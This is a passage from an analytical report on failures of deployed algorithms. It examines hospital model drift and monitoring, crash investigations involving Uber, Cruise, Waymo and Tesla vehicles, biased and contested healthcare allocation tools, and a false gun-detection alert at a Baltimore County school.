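False alarms are also a problem. If a hospital tested ten inputs for each of 17 algorithms every week, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per test, it would have to investigate eight or nine false alarms a week. A stricter test would produce fewer but take longer to detect a slow change. To judge a detector, researchers need to run it on many models whose later performance they know, then count both the failures it missed and its false alarms. The Perth simulation is a single success, and Kopanitsa's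 associations do not show how often missing data would have raised a false alarm.

Regulators leave the choice of method to hospitals and manufacturers. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European authorities call for monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance, and many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor models routinely.

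*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes reviewing a model when its AUROC falls by more than 5 percent or its calibration slope changes by more than 20 percent. Applied to Kopanitsa's figures, these limits would have flagged none of the four systems in the first six months. In the later period they would have flagged A and B for calibration and D for AUROC, but not C. A hospital that used only the AUROC limit would have missed System A, whose predictions of 80 percent had come to correspond to an actual probability of about 73 percent or less.

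### Retraining and repair

Regular retraining reduced errors in the Perth simulation. Over the five years, the average daily error was 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly and needed a quarter of the computation. Retraining every two years gave an average error of 3.9 beds, slightly better than every year, perhaps because the dates happened to suit the changes in the data.

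Nobody in Perth acted on the predictions, so the model did not affect the data used to retrain it. Where staff do act on a model's warnings, retraining can make the model worse, as in the earlier readmission example. Retraining also requires recent outcomes, which take weeks to arrive for a system like Kopanitsa's C.

The right repair depends on the cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding out what went wrong before deciding whether to retrain. At the Mayo Clinic, the nerve-fibre algorithm needed a new routing rule, and retraining would not have helped. If System A declined because vital signs were reaching it late, the hospital should first try to deliver them sooner. Retraining might restore the calibration, but the model would still estimate patients' risk without their latest measurements.

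## Investigations of automated vehicles

A single crash can reveal why an automated vehicle failed, whereas a hospital may need thousands of predictions to discover that a model's performance has declined, and may still not know why. The vehicle records what its sensors detected, how its software classified it, where the software predicted it would go and when the vehicle braked. Investigators use this record to find the step that failed. They can't find it from a crash rate, because a fleet that doesn't detect pedestrians could have the same rate as one that detects them but brakes too late, even though the two need different repairs.

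Two US agencies conduct most investigations of automated vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable causes of accidents and recommends changes, without assigning blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and looks for defects, which manufacturers correct through recalls. A recall of an automated vehicle is often only a software update. Both agencies get much of their evidence from the companies involved, including data recorded by the vehicles.

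### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the vehicle's data. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

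The software predicted an object's path by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's past positions.

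| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
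| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Without past positions, the software could not calculate that the woman was moving, so it treated her as stationary after nearly every new label. The exception was the last label, "bicycle", 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software assigned her a goal despite the missing history and placed her in the car's path. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, when she was walking across it.

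At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible and the situation became an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it was worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. The operator received no alert when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and in that case the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

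The software could have stopped the car in time if it had predicted her path correctly. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. It was still about 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact.

This was mainly a failure of rules that engineers had written, and nothing in the investigation shows that the system had learned a misleading cue from its training data. But the failure resembles a shortcut in one way, because the software predicted the woman's path from the class it had assigned her. Most objects in a lane travel along it, but she was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software had already discarded the positions that would have shown this. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash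 less severe.

The NTSB instead named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its failure to keep operators attentive among the contributing factors. Uber had disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. This left the operator as the main safeguard against the errors Uber expected a test system to make.

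### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injuring her.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. After hitting her, it misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to move to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi failed to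 detect where the woman was and was wrong about its own location.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops. But pulling over is meant to prevent further harm, and it does so only if nobody is under the car. A human driver who had just run over someone would be expected to find out where that person was before moving the car.

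The taxi's software misclassified the collision and then followed a rule that was reasonable for the collision it had registered. The software also seems to have lacked a rule to stay stopped when a pedestrian was just in front of the car and the sensors can no longer find her. Such a rule would have protected the woman despite the misclassification. Cummings's argument about top-down reasoning applies here, since a person would infer from the earlier events that she was probably under the car.

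Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, Cruise said the fault could arise when one of its cars had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. All the vehicles running that software therefore had the fault, although only an unusual accident exposed it.

The evidence is less independent than in the Uber case. Exponent's analysis accompanied a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included both Cruise and GM, as the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes. The main technical findings are still credible, because they show serious errors by Cruise, which paid for them, and match the defect Cruise described to NHTSA. Fortune reports that Cruise at first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, without mentioning the dragging. Cruise acknowledged that California suspended its driverless permits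 partly because of this omission.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until it moves or turns off its signals. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo repeatedly broke this law in Austin.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which most of its cars receive in mid-September |
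| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it, in the first event that Waymo later links to the defect |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the software in all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24 |
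| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the update was adequate |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to the August release, which changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

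This case comes closest of those here to a system misreading a purpose. A car blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out should move, but cars around a school bus with its stop arm out should stay still so that children can cross the road. The software misjudged the school bus's intention and drove as though making way for it. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method had learned this from examples, so the case does not prove a learned shortcut.

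The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so the failure was not simply a missing rule. Their rule to stay still for a school bus conflicted with their rule to get out of the way, and they wrongly gave priority to getting out of the way. The update reversed that priority.

Waymo's explanation may not cover every violation. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, says that some cars did not stop before reaching the bus. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes cars that drove past the first stop arm, stopped abruptly beside the bus, then passed the second. This looks more like late detection of the signals than a mistaken attempt at courtesy, although videos from outside a car cannot show what its software detected.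 Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, fewer than the 19 violations the district had counted.

### Did the update work?

Austin ISD quickly decided that Waymo's update had not fixed the problem. In a letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers wrote that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo announced the update on 5 November. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school. Hafezizadeh says the company disagreed.

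Those five violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. According to Hafezizadeh, two or three more violations followed, which are stronger evidence that the update failed. A test in a parking lot can show whether a car recognises a stop arm, but it may not reproduce the traffic that led the software to misjudge what a bus driver intended to do.

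NHTSA's new inquiry, a *recall query*, covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Violations therefore continued, but they may have become less frequent, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. For example, if cars broke the law 1.5 times a week for eight weeks before an update and once every two weeks for 30 school weeks after it, there would be 12 violations before and 15 after, even though the rate fell by two thirds.

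NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate incident rates. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, a later change may have worked, or the known violations may have had more than one cause. But a citation requires a camera and a decision by the police, and schools close for much of the summer, so the lack of citations does not rule out further violations.

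### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later violations had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, says the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

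The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to *remote assistance*, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. A fourth vehicle passed the bus while the question was pending. An assistant in Michigan then answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the vehicle behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and nobody was hurt.

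The immediate cause was a person's wrong answer to a question from the software. The software had already stopped the car, and the question was about exactly the right issue. A correct answer would probably have kept the car stopped. The December recall would not have prevented this error, because it dealt with cars incorrectly determining whether they were in the way.

The design of the system also contributed, since one wrong word was enough to override a correct stop. A car that waits needlessly delays a few people for a minute or so, but one that drives on wrongly may hit a child. Waymo could therefore require a second person to agree before a car passes anything that might be a loading school bus. An independent check of this kind would help both when a machine acts on a person's error, as here, and when people accept a machine's errors, as in the experiments with clinicians.

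The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or been careless, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

### Human drivers and the same buses

Illegal passes like those of the five other vehicles that morning are common in the district. Hafezizadeh puts the number at a little over 7,000 a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district fitted cameras to its buses. The current figure may be too low, because NewsNation reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025, at a time when its count for Waymo was 19.

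Waymo's cars thus accounted for roughly 0.3 percent of the known violations. How that compares with other drivers depends on how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus. If they made up 1 percent of the vehicles that do, they broke the law less than a third as often per encounter as other drivers, but if they made up 0.1 percent, they broke it almost three times as often. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo says it believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Checking this would require the number of encounters between its cars and stopped buses as well as the number of violations.

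Even a lower rate would not be conclusive. Hafezizadeh attributes the fall in violations since the district installed cameras to fewer repeat offenders, so some drivers seem to learn from a fine. A fine does not change how a Waymo car drives unless engineers change the software, but a successful change corrects thousands of cars within days.

### Caution near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that she got out of a queued car and quickly crossed the road between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. She had minor injuries.

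The car was well within the 25 mph limit at that spot. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact, a distance the car would cover in less than two seconds at 17 mph. It was half past eight, when parents were dropping off their children. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate caution given how close it was to the school and how likely it was to meet young pedestrians.

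A speed limit is a proxy for a safe speed. Where children are getting out of queued cars, a careful driver might go slower than the limit because a child could step out from any gap. If Waymo's software relied on the limit and took no account of the queue, it followed the proxy without achieving the goal of driving at a safe speed. The crash can't yet be counted as an example of pattern matching, because the preliminary account doesn't show whether the software did this, or whether a careful human driver would have avoided the girl, who came out from between two vehicles.

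### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

In the Uber and Cruise cases, the software misinterpreted what the sensors detected. NHTSA's Tesla inquiry concerns whether Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects when its own sensors are failing. FSD is a level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, and it relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

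In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also reports crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

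This is a silent failure caused by a lack of ability. A camera blinded by the sun captures little information, so the software could not find a car in the image even if it understood the purpose of its task. But it could still recognise that the image was poor, slow down and warn the driver, and the alleged defect is that it did not do so in time.

The human driver is supposed to be the safeguard. Drivers can usually see glare or fog, but not how well the software copes with it. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. A driver who has watched FSD handle bright sunshine many times has some reason to expect it to do so again.

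Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. "Affected" could mean as little as an earlier warning, and the other six crashes would presumably have happened even with the update. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars. In its July letter, NHTSA also asks about a "direct photon count" feature, which Tesla says reduces the effect of glare, and about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, which the company removed, but it does not show that radar would have prevented these crashes.

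An operator of driverless taxis can also keep its cars away from conditions they can't handle. In a separate recall in 2026, Waymo temporarily tightened the weather restrictions on its cars while it developed a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. Tesla's customers decide when to switch FSD on, so their safety depends more on the information the car gives them about its limits.

### A fleet getting worse or a fault found slowly

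A constant fault will produce a steady stream of incidents, so news reports of one violation after another do not necessarily mean that a fleet is deteriorating. If a fault causes one incident per 10 million miles, a fleet driving a million miles a week will have one about every ten weeks. If the fleet grows to five million miles a week, it will have one about every two weeks, although each mile is as safe as before.

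The Uber and Cruise faults were of this constant kind, and neither system had to get worse before someone was hurt. The rule that discarded an object's history was in Uber's software for as long as the company used that version, and the car presumably applied it to many pedestrians and cyclists without harming them. All 950 Cruise vehicles had the fault that caused the dragging, and one accident revealed it.

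Waymo's cars got worse around school buses, apparently all at once. The company says that its feature for not obstructing buses had existed for some time but caused this behaviour only after the August 2025 release. That release spread through the fleet in mid-September, and evidence of the problem then accumulated with each incident. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October after noticing an increased rate of such events, as good monitoring should allow. NHTSA, which opened its first inquiry that month, suspected that the problem was older and considered earlier similar incidents likely because the cars drove about 2 million miles a week, School Transportation News reported. Records of encounters with school buses before August 2025 could show whether the company is right.

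The company changed its software, and an improvement in one kind of prediction seems to have damaged another kind of behaviour. School buses and their signals had not changed, so this was not drift in the sense used for hospital models. Frequent updates make such damage a recurring risk for automated vehicles, since every release can introduce a fault that earlier tests had ruled out.

The available evidence cannot show whether the fault in Tesla's FSD is constant or growing. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents as well as the original nine crashes, but people may also be driving more miles with FSD. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting in some periods. An apparent increase could therefore be the result of better counting. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly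 mileage in each driving mode, which would make it possible to calculate a rate. It also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term the company often uses internally when measuring the system's performance.

None of these cases shows the slow loss of accuracy that Kopanitsa measured in hospitals. Road vehicles may rarely have this problem, or investigators may miss it because they start from crashes and violations. A camera that gets slightly worse each month, for example, would not appear in an accident file until the first crash.

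### Crash rates per mile

Investigators study cases in which something went wrong, so their work can't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers overall. That requires comparing the cars' crashes per distance driven with the human rate. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo says its cars have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", which means a rate about 92 percent lower. If this is even roughly right, the cars have prevented many injuries, and the faults described above have to be weighed against that benefit.

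The figure is Waymo's own claim, made while it was announcing a recall, and its meaning depends on how the company compared its cars with human drivers. Human crash rates include crashes involving drunk drivers, icy roads and old cars with poor brakes. Waymo chooses its cities and can suspend its service in bad weather. A fair comparison would use human crashes in the same places, on the same kinds of road and at the same times of day, and would define crashes the same way for both. Driverless cars record even light contact, while people often don't report minor collisions, so a comparison that ignored this difference could also make driverless cars look worse than they are.

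The result also depends on which human driver the vehicle is compared with, since the average driver is a lower standard than a sober and attentive one. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary traffic with driverless taxis would reduce injuries. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a ride with a careful friend needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

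Comparisons of crash rates are uncertain when they rely on few crashes. Suppose human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 48 crashes over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet had four such crashes, or one-twelfth as many. Because of chance, the fleet's expected number could be anywhere from about one to ten. The fleet could therefore be anywhere from about five times to more than forty times better than human drivers.

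Deaths are much rarer. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. On US roads, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have about a 30 percent chance of covering that distance without a death. At that point, a record of no deaths or two deaths would have been weak evidence of how the cars compared with human drivers.

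A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect, so the violations in Austin did not affect its crash rate. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, 24 passes would have about a 0.2 percent chance of doing so, and the crash rate would almost certainly be the same whether or not the cars obeyed the law. With thousands of cars passing buses for years, the chance would no longer be small. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on violations before anybody is hurt, even if the fleet has a better overall record than human drivers.

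A crash rate for Tesla's FSD would measure the software and its supervising driver together, because the driver may prevent many of the system's errors. A low rate could come from good software, attentive drivers, or drivers who switch the system off when the road gets difficult, so it would not show how the cars would perform without a driver.

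## Cases from care allocation, school security and military targeting

Investigators of a vehicle crash can start from its time, its place and the vehicle's recording. When an algorithm leaves a sick patient off a list for extra help, there is no obvious event to investigate, and the patient may never learn that the list exists. Researchers found one such fault, in a type of software that affects millions of Americans, by comparing the software's scores with patients' health.

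### Cost of care in place of need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as more of a nurse's time. Places are limited, so many systems buy software that ranks patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used commercial product at a large teaching hospital. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, and the hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent.

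Cost is a convenient proxy for need because sick people use more care and insurers already have the bills, but it also depends on whether people get care when they are ill. Care for Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit of its predictions against the bills would have found little wrong.

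Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against signs of illness instead, including chronic conditions and poorly controlled blood pressure. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had about 26 percent more chronic conditions.

To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent figure is a benchmark for treating equally ill patients equally, and a repaired algorithm might not reach it. When the team trained new models on the same kind of data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the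 model predicted cost and 26.7 percent if it predicted the number of chronic conditions.

The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, using the same inputs and training method. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent. This was a first joint experiment, so the result does not show what the developer later sold to hospitals.

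This is the clearest case of a wrong proxy. The software predicted cost, as its developer had trained it to do, and a more accurate prediction would not have removed the bias. The audit measured who was selected but not what happened to those left out. Some may have found help elsewhere, and the harm to the others depends on how much the extra help would have benefited them.

### An insurer's forecast of recovery

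Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It acquired the tool in 2020 when it bought naviHealth for more than $1 billion.

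The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of its insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). They also allege that the tool overrode the judgement of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson calls it a guide to the help a patient may need and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

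Both accounts can be true if people made the formal decisions but had strong reasons to follow the forecast. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. For a 17-day stay, 1 percent is about four hours, so the goal presumably applied to averages over many patients.

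If STAT's report is right, the goal would also have made the tool hard to evaluate, an example of Goodhart's law. A forecast looks accurate when patients' stays match it, and staff had instructions to make them match. Suppose the tool projects 17 days for a patient who needs 25, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. If the patient then goes home, the prediction will look perfect in the record.

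The court has not decided whether any of this happened. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth then got an extra month because some of the records went back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether the company had waited too long to raise a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

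### What successful appeals can show

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials and patients appeal 20 of them, or 0.2 percent. If 18 appeals succeed, the reversal rate is 90 percent, but nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if those 9,980 were all right, to 99.98 percent, if they were all wrong.

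People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases or determined relatives probably appeal more often, which would make the reversal rate higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. The frailest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would have the opposite effect. A reversal may also reflect medical evidence that the insurer didn't have at first. And a wrong denial is not always the tool's error, since a reviewer may have misapplied a reasonable forecast. Appeals also don't reveal cases where the tool projected too long a stay, because nobody would appeal those.

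In official figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, the share of denials that appear wrong is much higher among appealed denials than in a random sample of all denials. A June letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) cites reports by the inspector general of the US health department, who found in 2018 that 75 percent of appeals against denied requests succeeded. In 2026, the inspector general found that 95 percent of appeals succeeded for care after a hospital stay. The letter takes the first figure to suggest that denials were "often unfounded", but patients and providers had appealed only about 1 percent of denials in the years the 2018 report covered. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers examined a random sample of denied requests, appealed or not, and judged that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules.

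The 13 percent figure is a much better estimate of how often denials were wrong, although it comes from a single week in 2019 and covers many insurers and methods of review. Insurers deny millions of requests a year, so even that rate affects a lot of people. Clinicians could answer most of the factual questions in the lawsuit by reviewing a similar sample of cases in which UnitedHealth's staff used nH Predict, judging each case without seeing the forecast.

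### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. That changed for some services on 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot. Technology companies use AI to help review requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior approval in the history of traditional Medicare.

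CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. Averted spending is a proxy for averted waste, but refusing a treatment that a patient needs saves as much as refusing a useless one at the same price. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) recalls that auditors whom CMS once paid on a similar basis issued so many denials that a large backlog of appeals built up. As safeguards, CMS now requires a licensed clinician to make any decision against coverage and also ties a company's payment to measures of quality. Whether these are enough has to be tested, and the experiments on clinicians who saw wrong AI advice give some reason to doubt the first.

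Appeals will be an even poorer guide here than in Medicare Advantage. DLA Piper explains that a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. If a doctor gets an unfavourable answer and decides not to risk working unpaid, neither the doctor nor the patient will appear in the appeal figures.

CMS had released no comprehensive data by the time of the DelBene letter in June, so most of the early evidence comes from the pilot's critics. A *Snapshot Report* from Sen. Cantwell's office, based on figures from 16 hospitals in Washington State, finds that patients are waiting longer for care. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints from providers. EFF says the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients.

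Complaints tend to come from cases that went badly, so they cannot show how often cases go badly. The longer waits are probably real, but they don't show that the AI makes mistakes, because most of these services needed no approval before and a review by people alone would also have caused delays. To separate the effect of the AI from that of the approval requirement, CMS could send a random share of requests to reviewers who work without AI, then compare the waiting times and have independent doctors check a sample of decisions from each group.

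The pilot's future is uncertain. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that a House committee voted in September 2025 to block the pilot's funding, but Congress left that provision out of the final law. A later Government Accountability Office determination has opened another route to repeal, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

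### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, software the school district uses to search security camera footage for guns, flagged him. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the crisp packet.

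Reviewers rejected the software's mistaken alert within two minutes, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
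| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal passed on the alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", so a principal could see an alert without being part of the review. The police response therefore started with a phone call outside the system. Officers set out in response to a report of a person with a weapon, which was based on a doubtful image that reviewers had already dismissed. Someone in the county police had helped to cancel the alert, but the officers evidently did not learn this in time.

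This is almost the reverse of automation bias. The human reviewers checked the alert correctly and quickly, but someone caused harm by acting on it without knowing the result. A more accurate detector would have prevented this incident, but so would a rule requiring people to confirm an alert's status before calling the police about it.

Allen told a local television station that he had been holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out", according to CNN. Maryland's inspector general for education later concluded that his hand movement, not the packet, had triggered the alert, The Baltimore Banner reports. The inspector general found no bias in the system and called for more training. People holding guns often hold their hands in a particular way, so the software seems to have misread that cue. Testing this would require running the software on images of the same gesture with a packet,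 with a phone and with nothing, and nobody has reported doing so.

Spokespeople for the company and the district defended the technology. If its purpose is to send suspicious images to a person, it can be working normally when it flags a harmless one. But the number of harmless images it flags matters, and the false-alarm rate can't be determined from the incident or the district's account of it. No independent measurement of that rate seems to be public for camera systems like Omnilert, even though the county's contract is worth $2.6 million, according to Parker and Pryce in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*.

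False-alarm figures are available for a different technology, the walk-through scanners made by Evolv, which has a $5.5 million contract with Baltimore City's schools. New York's police tried the scanners in subway stations for a month in 2024. In 2,749 scans, they found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms. That is a false alarm in only 4.3 percent of scans, but about nine in ten alerts were false.

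Cameras that watch a school all day could do worse on that second measure. If a district had 1,000 cameras and each raised one false alarm a year, reviewers would get nearly three false alarms a day. If a real gun appeared on camera once a year, only about one alert in 1,000 would be right, even if the software never missed a gun. By the time the gun appeared, reviewers might be in the habit of cancelling alerts.

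### The strike on a school in Minab

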